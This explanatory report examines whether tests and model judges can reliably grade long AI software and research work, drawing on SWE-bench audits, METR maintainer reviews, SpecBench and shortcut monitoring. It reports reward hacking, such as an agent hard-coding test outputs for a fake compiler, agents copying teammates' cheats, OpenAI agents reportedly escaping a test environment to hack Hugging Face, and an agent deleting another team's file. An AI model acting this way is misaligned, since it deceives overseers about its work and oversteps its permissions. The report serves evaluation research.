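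Greenblatt offers some indirect support for carry-over. He compares three kinds of software and research task: those an agent can easily check as it works, those only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He sees performance drop much more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If he is right, whether a developer can grade a task in training matters less than verifier's law suggests. Agents' success on huge software projects would also be weak evidence of how well they do on reports and research, where they cannot simply run a test to find their mistakes.

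### Paying for environments and experts

Douglas makes a more modest claim that doesn't need much carry-over. He told Patel that, given enough of the right data, current training methods could automate white-collar work even without further improvement. Bricken thought this would hold even if developers had to teach models every task individually. Douglas said the cost of collecting the data would be trivial compared with what employers pay in salaries.

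For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy environments. The interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that a very complex software task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. The article cites a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At the usual price, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

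Longer tasks would cost more. If a month-long task cost $20,000, $1 billion would buy 50,000 of them. At 160 hours each, they would contain 8 million hours of work, or about 900 years counted continuously, as Mechanize does. Reaching Mechanize's figure of 10,000 years would cost about $11 billion. That is a large sum, but less than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend in 2026 on computing power for research and development, as reported by Barber and Denain. A developer can also reuse a task for later models, and sellers charge much less when they can sell the same task to several companies.

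In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), Mechanize argues that developers should spend more on each task, choosing a few carefully built tasks with informative rewards over many cheap, similar ones with weaker rewards. The company estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing power on each task during training. If so, a $200 task with a bad grader costs far more in wasted computing power than it saves. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its plans also depend on good graders being possible for difficult work, because it has said it will build environments for tasks including long ones "that lack clear criteria for success".

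The premise is that money can buy good graders as well as many graders. The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". Managing experts and checking their work was hard, though finding them was not especially hard. One interviewee worried about contractors who secretly hand their work to a language model. Another founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required. More spending may ease this, but if good supervisors are scarce, the number of good tasks will grow more slowly than spending.

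Greenblatt used to be sceptical of this argument. In a September 2025 post titled *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he described a claim he kept hearing, that developers had so far trained on poor environments and would see a jump in performance once they had good ones.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Seven months later, Greenblatt wrote that agents had exceeded his expectations and that he was now more optimistic about what reinforcement learning could do. He had expected the time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100 times. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

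In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. In March she guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, although she doubted that METR could write enough new tasks to measure it.

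By contrast, an optimistic forecast turned out roughly right. In 2025 Douglas told Patel that within a year agents would do close to a day of a junior software engineer's work, and METR's February estimate is consistent with that. If careful forecasters keep underestimating progress, it makes sense to be wary of new reasons to expect a slowdown, including the difficulty of grading.

But Cotra and Greenblatt had both expected steady progress, not a stall, and progress was faster than they expected. It exceeded their expectations most on well-specified software, where verifier's law predicts fast progress. The record is therefore good evidence that a task's length is not a barrier in itself, but much weaker evidence about long work that is hard to grade. Greenblatt still expects judgment to improve more slowly than other abilities.

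### Rebuilding the grader with each generation

The Qwen Team accepts much of the case for a limit but expects training to continue as designers repeatedly rebuild the grader, with each version giving useful rewards until the agent catches up with it. According to *The Verification Horizon*, a grader can also stop being useful even if the agent doesn't cheat. If its designers tuned it on weak work, it may give all strong attempts similar scores, leaving the agent little to learn from.

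The team's training on bug fixes shows what rebuilding involves. A monitor checks the record of each attempt for known shortcuts, such as opening the original fix online, and the training program penalises attempts that used one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model examines a sample of recent attempts, prioritising those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list before the next stretch. Nobody has to foresee every shortcut, but a person or model has to recognise new ones after the agent has started using them.

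Microsoft researchers apply the same idea to the whole environment. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve simulated applications for agents that operate computers, with graders that inspect each application's database. The researchers argue that an environment's value depends partly on whether it improves alongside the model. According to Microsoft's summary, feedback from each graded run updates both the application and the agent.

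The three views imply different rates of progress. If grading sets a limit, agents will keep improving at work a program can check, but on long deliverables they will improve more slowly, or their scores will rise without the work getting better. If developers overcome the limit, long deliverables will improve at closer to the pace of checkable work, and better agents will make grading steadily less of a problem. On the Qwen Team's view, quality will rise each time developers rebuild the grader, then level off or fall while the reward keeps rising, until the next repair.

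The average pace would then depend on how long it takes to rebuild the grader. Suppose each grader supports six weeks of useful training. If the next one takes two weeks to build, the agent improves three quarters of the time. If it takes eight weeks, the agent improves less than half the time, unless developers start on the next grader before the current one fails. Rebuilding could become slower as flaws become harder to find, or faster as models get better at finding them, so on this view overall progress could be fast or slow.

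### Where the views disagree

The disagreement comes down largely to six factual questions:

1. **Test suites.** How much of the quality of a large software project can tests measure, and how often do agents pass them with bad work? Frequent false positives would undermine the plan to write answer keys in advance.
2. **Model judges.** What mistakes do language models make when they judge long reports and codebases, and do stronger models make fewer of them? If they don't, graders will not improve along with agents.
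3. **Rubrics and judging agents.** When developers use these as a training reward, does the work improve by independent measures, or does only the score rise? The Qwen Team's view implies that it improves for a while, and that a better grader can restart the improvement.
4. **Constructed tasks.** How much long work can developers turn into tasks with a checkable end, such as copying an existing program, and which skills do these tasks leave out?
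5. **Human review.** What do experts and users cost as graders, and how much improvement does their time buy? The answer determines how far developers can spend their way past the problem.
6. **Carry-over.** Does training on checkable tasks improve work that nobody can easily check, and by how much? If the effect is large, long deliverables will need few rewards of their own, and errors in grading them will matter less.

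## Test suites as graders of large software projects

Most training on software uses tests as the grader because they cost little to run and thousands of copies can run at once. Whether tests can grade large codebases depends on how often they fail good work and pass bad work, and on whether these errors become more common as programs grow.

### From a code change to a graded task

Open-source projects keep a public record of their changes. Someone proposes a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits that often comes with new tests. A *maintainer*, who looks after the project, decides whether to merge it. Developers turn merged pull requests into graded tasks by the method described earlier, keeping a task only if its tests fail without the fix and pass with it.

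SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of tasks made this way from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests. One set checks the repair, and its tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The other checks that the repair broke nothing else, and its tests pass both before and after. The agent sees neither set, and succeeds only if its code passes every test.

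Suppose a hospital's billing program charges patients for their whole stay again each time they change rooms. The new test creates a patient who moved once and checks that the bill is $400, but the broken program charges $800. An agent that halves the bill of everyone who has moved will pass, which is a false positive, because a patient who moved twice would still be charged 50% too much. Another agent might fix the cause in a function called `room_total`, while the test calls `stay_total`, the name the original author used. The test would then fail correct work, a false negative. The fail-then-pass check catches neither error because it runs the tests only on the broken program and the original author's repair.

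### Good fixes that fail

OpenAI had tried to remove such faults from SWE-bench. In 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed. OpenAI found more in 2026, when it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 unaudited tasks have no faults.

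The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct fixes without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The task described only one of the bugs, but its tests covered all three.

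Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from later versions of the software. Passing a task like this therefore partly depends on what was in the model's training data.

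OpenAI recommended a benchmark with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Human-supervised agents found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers found 34.1% broken. In some of the broken tasks, the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. Pass rates on the benchmark had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model with that pass rate must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

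Developers build training tasks from pull requests in the same way, so these faults also affect rewards. To find them, the Qwen Team built a judge, an agent that explores the project and its tests and decides whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. *The Verification Horizon* compares several versions of this judge with human labels, using F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms. The versions scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 on clarity, but only between 75 and 81 on whether the tests matched. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be flawed than tasks it usually solved. A developer who selects for difficulty by choosing tasks with low pass rates will therefore collect many flawed ones.

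When the team trained a model only on tasks the judge approved, the model's scores rose on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified. An improvement is plausible, but these benchmarks have so many faults of their own that they measure it only roughly.

Even a correct failing grade doesn't show how much progress an agent made. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Rollout Ends* that an agent may reproduce a bug and find the module responsible but not finish the repair. Pass-or-fail grading gives it the same zero as an agent that browsed unrelated files.

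### Passing fixes that maintainers would reject

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review to see whether inadequate work can pass tests. It used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original authors' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and considered none of them ready to merge.

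Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task originally took. The two projects have unusually strict standards, so other projects might have accepted some of this work.

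The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), replaced METR's own reviewers with four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 sets of edits by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests, along with original human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

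METR therefore treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's work, METR counts that as $34/68 = 50\%$. On this scale, the models' merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test pass rates on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the work that passed. Some of the rejected work was only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not fix the problem.

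METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one try each and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. But during training, a grader usually scores finished, unrevised attempts like the ones these maintainers reviewed, and the tests would have rewarded all 265.

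The maintainers also looked at 31 attempts that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid fix on only one task. OpenAI's audit seems to conflict with this result because it covered tasks that OpenAI's model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. A flawed test also causes a wrong grade only when an agent submits a valid fix that the test rejects. And with only 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

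### SpecBench

The human fixes in METR's 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much larger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification. The reference programs range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

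Each task has two test suites. The agent can run the visible tests whenever it likes, and each of these checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine the same features in the way a real user would. According to Zhao and colleagues, they require nothing that the specification does not, and the reference program passes both suites. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

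$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

One task is to write a database that answers SQL queries. To list every department whose average salary is above $50,000, for example, the database has to join the table of employees to the table of departments, group the rows by department, and filter the groups. One agent's database could do each of these separately, but its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table, so queries of this kind failed. The database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of $\Delta = 65$ percentage points.

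In about 2,000 runs with a range of models, agents nearly always passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000.

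Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, which supports the forecast that better agents will make grading easier. But every model had a gap, and agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points across the three methods the researchers used to choose between successive versions of the program. More rounds of revision did not reliably help either.

Program size explains only about 21% of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Programs over 25,000 lines are about nine times as long as those under 10,000, but both groups have roughly 50 visible tests per task, so the longer programs have about one test per thousand lines and the shorter ones about ten. The kernel has only 36 visible tests. The gap might therefore grow with size because larger programs have fewer tests per line, which a developer can fix by writing more tests.

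Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help when an agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent. But the SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement there amounts to only about three tests.

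The experiment involved no training. It shows how agents behave when they can see the tests and revise their work until it passes. A model trained for a long time on the richer tests might learn to build better programs.

### What counts as hacking

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign of hacking. In one clear case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search method kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

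The SQL database, by contrast, looks like ordinary bad engineering, and Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent was not deliberately hacking. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and programs that could not combine features or handle unusual cases were much more common. So the gap mostly measures faulty work that passed the visible tests, and it cannot be read as a rate of cheating. A small gap does not guarantee quality either, because a compiler that does not work at all fails both suites and has a gap of zero.

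*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) counts cheating directly by planting shortcuts in coding tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one, so honest mistakes are not counted as cheating.

For training, though, the SQL database may be the harder problem. A developer can penalise an agent for copying answers, but the agent that wrote the database did nothing forbidden. Training cannot reinforce a lucky pass, but this design will pass tests of single features every time, so an agent trained on them would have no reason to abandon it. If all eight attempts in a group pass every test, the model learns nothing from the difference between a database that works and one that fails two thirds of realistic queries.

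### A compiler built against existing tests

Some kinds of software, such as compilers, already have very good tests. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the programming of one to 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can compile the Linux kernel and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

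Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the grader must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes, and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added an automatic check on every change.

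The Linux kernel was difficult for another reason. Compiling it is in effect one large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. He compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files their compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. This replaced a single uninformative failure with many that helped locate bugs. A developer whose agents were writing a new hospital billing system would have no such reference program, so the usefulness of this method depends on how many long tasks developers can build around existing programs.

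Zhao and colleagues later ran a version of the compiler on SpecBench's compiler task. About half of the 299 held-out tests came from the main test suite that the agents had worked with, but 61 others checked whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It did very well on valid programs and failed mostly by accepting invalid ones, such as a program that calls a function with too many arguments. The agents' main test suite, with more than 900 programs, checks only that valid programs run correctly, so nobody noticed the problem. Zhao and colleagues count the 14.5-point difference as reward hacking, but nothing they report suggests that the agents were exploiting the missing tests.

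Carlini reports other shortcomings that the tests did not measure. The compiler produces slower programs than GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and an expert would have written much better source code for the compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software. Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code.

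By the end, Carlini could not fix several of the remaining faults, because new features and repairs frequently broke what already worked. If poor design caused this, then bad design eventually makes tests fail on a long enough project, and a grader that used only tests could penalise some of it. But the penalty would come long after the decisions that caused it, and only if the project ran that long.

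### Monitoring for shortcuts during training

None of these experiments trained a model on the test results. The Qwen Team did, and compared two training runs on bug fixes. In one, the only reward came from the tests. In the other, the team also penalised attempts in which the monitor described earlier found a known shortcut. The team then evaluated both models on three versions of SWE-bench. The averages were as follows (the last row adds the two above it):

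| Share of attempts | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a known shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed, using a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, without a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, even though more than 40% of its passes involved a shortcut, and more than half did on SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* also shows that the overall pass rate in the run without a monitor could keep rising while passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. This is the pattern to expect when a model can learn a trick that the grader does not catch.

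The 20-point rise in honest passes may overstate how much the agents improved. The monitor that guided the training also classified passes as honest, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as honest work. An agent that looked up a fix might also have been able to write one itself, so some of the rise may come from agents using abilities they already had. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can suppress a known shortcut without stopping the model from improving.

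It is less clear how far this carries over to large projects. An agent fixing a bug from a public project can look up the published fix, a shortcut that does not exist for a new codebase. But the monitor works by recognising suspicious actions, and an agent can build a badly designed database without taking any.

### How often current agents cheat

The problem also occurs outside training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

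In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design. The scenarios are set in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent whose task was to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Results for some of the models are:

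| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reward hacking may be inevitable, as the Qwen Team argues, but its frequency varies enormously, even among models from one developer. Some developers have evidently found ways to keep it low on tasks like these. The rates don't show how they did it, or whether the models would cheat as rarely on a project that lasts weeks. Gray Swan also counts only cheating, so an agent gets a perfect score if it honestly writes a bad program that passes its tests.

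How often agents cheat also depends on whether they see cheating succeed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that could see each other's work. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any other work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Developers who divide a large project among many agents, as Carlini did, may therefore have to remove rejected work from the shared record as well as refuse to reward it.

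### What tests leave unmeasured

A developer can close many of the gaps described so far by adding tests, including tests of invalid programs and combinations of features, but other qualities of the software are harder to test.

**Maintainability.** METR's reviewers complained of code that was verbose, brittle or hard to read. Programs called linters can check formatting, but how easy a design will be to change depends on which changes are needed later.

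An ordinary test checks that a program does something it should, but a secure program must also resist every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. A developer can test for known weaknesses and have other agents try to break in, but a failed attack does not prove that the program is safe. Carlini, who used to break into companies' software for a living to find its weaknesses, writes that he worries about programmers deploying code they have never personally verified.

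Tests of whether software is fit for its purpose are only as good as their writer's understanding of that purpose. If a hospital's specification for a billing system leaves out patients with two insurers, the tests probably will too, and the system will pass them all and still be of little use to the clerks.

Tests may be enough for training even though they don't measure code quality directly. An agent that learns to write working programs might also learn to write clean ones, because clean programs are easier to get working. METR's results are slight evidence for this because most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, though METR cannot tell what in Anthropic's training produced it.

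An experiment could settle whether tests are enough to grade large projects. A developer would train an agent on projects of 10,000 to 100,000 lines, with tests as the only reward, and save copies of the model during training. Maintainers would review each copy's work alongside human work without knowing which was which. Security specialists would try to break into the programs, and engineers new to each project would add a feature while being timed. Tests would be enough for software of that kind if the agent's results on these measures improved along with its pass rate and reached those of human programs of similar size. If the pass rate kept rising while the other results levelled off or fell, developers would need another grader.

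METR's data on maintainers are the nearest substitute so far. Across the five models, merge rates rose more slowly than test pass rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But that difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, and when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, it shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The data are therefore consistent with merge rates either falling further behind test pass rates or keeping pace with them.

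## How language models err when they judge long reports and codebases

Model judges can grade much of what tests leave out. Without an answer key, they can check a program's source code for needless complexity or follow a report's argument. They are also cheap. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of $0.13 per query for its judge. How far a developer can rely on such judges depends on what they overlook and whether an agent can learn to exploit those oversights.

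### Scoring one piece of work or comparing two

A judge can score each piece of work on its own or read two and choose the better. Scoring takes less reading, because eight attempts need only eight scores but 28 comparisons if each is compared with every other. But in early experiments by Du and colleagues, judges tended to give uniformly high scores to reports they read alone. If a judge gives all eight attempts 9 out of 10, the model being trained learns nothing from them.

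The benchmark that came out of this work has 100 research tasks, written by specialists in 22 fields. The judge draws up criteria for each task, reads the agent's report beside a reference report on the same task, and scores both. The final score is

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{agent}}}{s_{\text{agent}} + s_{\text{reference}}}$$

so a report that gets 6 against the reference's 8 ends up with 6/14, or about 0.43. Eight attempts then need only eight comparisons. Without the reference, the judge's agreement with experts fell from 71.3% of report pairs to 66.6%.

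In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found that judges without a rubric did better when they compared reports than when they scored them one at a time. Each of the benchmark's 331 sets contains two to four reports of similar length on the same question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports 92% of the time, but put four in the right order only 33% of the time. The best of the 19 models did so 61% of the time. Only 33 sets had four reports, and other model judges with task-specific rubrics determined which order counted as right. Human reviewers removed only the sets where they disagreed completely.

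### Agreement with experts

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts. That number means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with each other, because no judge can consistently match people who disagree. Du and colleagues had three experts score reports by four agents on each of 50 tasks. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, and the experts agreed with each other on 68.4%.

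A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. A judge that was right 85% of the time would agree with an expert on $0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 71\%$ of pairs. The results are therefore consistent with a judge slightly more accurate than a single expert, but also with a less accurate judge that makes the same mistakes as the experts, for instance because both favor reports with long bibliographies.

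Other studies have found similar parity. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from 54% to 80%. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other. The exception was soundness, on which the experts also agreed least.

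The results change when the questions are more specific. In the Scale AI-led project *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked nine annotators and three model judges whether 303 reports met criteria that people had written for each task, 2,593 criteria in all. The model judges' macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on passes and on failures, was between 0.72 and 0.76, 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement. When the judges could also answer "partially satisfied", their scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

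| Study | Work judged | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Reports on 50 tasks | 71.3% of pairs | 68.4% of pairs |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of research reports | 68% | 58% |
| *InsightPro* | 72 research ideas | Correlation of 0.59 | Correlation of 0.57 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 303 reports, by criterion | F1 of 0.72–0.76 | 12–17 points higher |

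Judges thus match experts on overall quality partly because experts disagree about it. Where people can agree on an answer, the judges fall short.

If researchers keep only the items on which people disagreed, human agreement will necessarily be low, and the judge will look good by comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tests for this effect in software engineering judges. Validation is also easier to pass when annotators review the judge's score instead of giving their own. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning on 254 criteria and called them reasonable 97.5% of the time. But someone who has just read a plausible explanation may accept a score they would not have given.

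A judge can rank agents correctly while grading individual reports badly. When Du and colleagues averaged scores over all 50 tasks, the judge's averages for four agents correlated almost perfectly with the experts' (0.995). A judge simply asked for a score did nearly as well (0.989), but it agreed with the experts on only 58.9% of pairs of reports, not far above chance. Averaging had cancelled most of its errors. A benchmark needs only the average, but a training reward depends on judgments of single attempts, and attempts by one model are probably more alike than reports by four different agents.

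### When 80% agreement is weak

Raw agreement is especially misleading if most of the work passes. Suppose an expert and a judge each check 100 criteria:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 5 |

The judge in the table and the expert agree on 80 criteria, but a judge that passed everything without reading the work would agree with the expert on 85. The judge in the table found only 5 of the 15 faults, and 10 of the 15 faults it reported were not real.

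Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of the items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by luck alone, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge in the table and the grader it is compared with agree on 80% of the criteria. Each passes 85% of them, so they would agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ by chance, and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.745)/0.255 \approx 0.22$. If each had passed half the criteria, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The judge's macro F1 is 0.61, the average of 0.88 on passes and 0.33 on failures.

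Published agreement figures shrink in the same way, though usually by less. In *DRBench* (2025), people and a model judge decided whether each of 264 findings in research reports appeared on a list of correct findings. They agreed on 91.3%, with a kappa of 0.68. *ARE-bench* (2026) compares a DeepSeek judge with a Qwen judge on 9,874 checklist items from research work. They agreed on 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.72. But of the 1,764 items that the DeepSeek judge marked as failed, the Qwen judge passed 648 (37%). These items have no human labels, so it isn't known which judge was right.

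*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. It reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that people have compared, corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, since 85% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

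### Systematic biases

As with tests, a judge that consistently rewards something other than quality does more harm in training than one that makes random errors, because an agent can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards.

The best-known bias is favouring an answer because of its position, which Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the two answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the verdicts that change anyway when a judge is given the same pair again. Swapping changed 37% and 21% of verdicts by the two judges from 2024, and at most 6% by any of the five from 2026. Order may matter mainly when the two answers are close in quality. The researchers also tested models that output a probability for each answer instead of text. Across most of the biases tested, irrelevant changes flipped 30%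 of the verdicts to which these models had given a probability below 60%, and 3% of those above 90%. Attempts by the same agent are often close in quality, so order could still matter in training.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgements. Repeating the question in the same order does not help. Norman and colleagues found that two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave very consistent verdicts while strongly favouring one position.

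Length is harder to separate from quality. A judge may take it as a sign of thoroughness, but longer reports often are more thorough. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three research agents, but could not tell how much of this was bias. Experiments that alter length give clearer results. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88% of the time. Most also had some general preference for length, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers. The newest judges seem to penalize added length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 judges became noticeably more likely to reject it. Researchers can control for length statistically or compare only pieces of similar length, as Liu and colleagues did by keeping reports within 10% of each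 other's length.

Judges also respond to style. They may treat a confident tone as evidence of quality because it often accompanies good work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, cites audits in which model reviewers rewarded confident overclaiming and marked papers down for disclosing risks. An agent trained on such verdicts would learn to leave out its caveats. Lukassen and colleagues found a related effect when they rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The accuracy of a typical model that outputs probabilities fell from 99% to 42%, and the ordinary 2026 judges were no more resistant than those from 2024. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the changed verdicts. These judges already had six specific qualities to consider, so the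 common remedy of assessing specific qualities instead of an overall impression did not prevent the drop.

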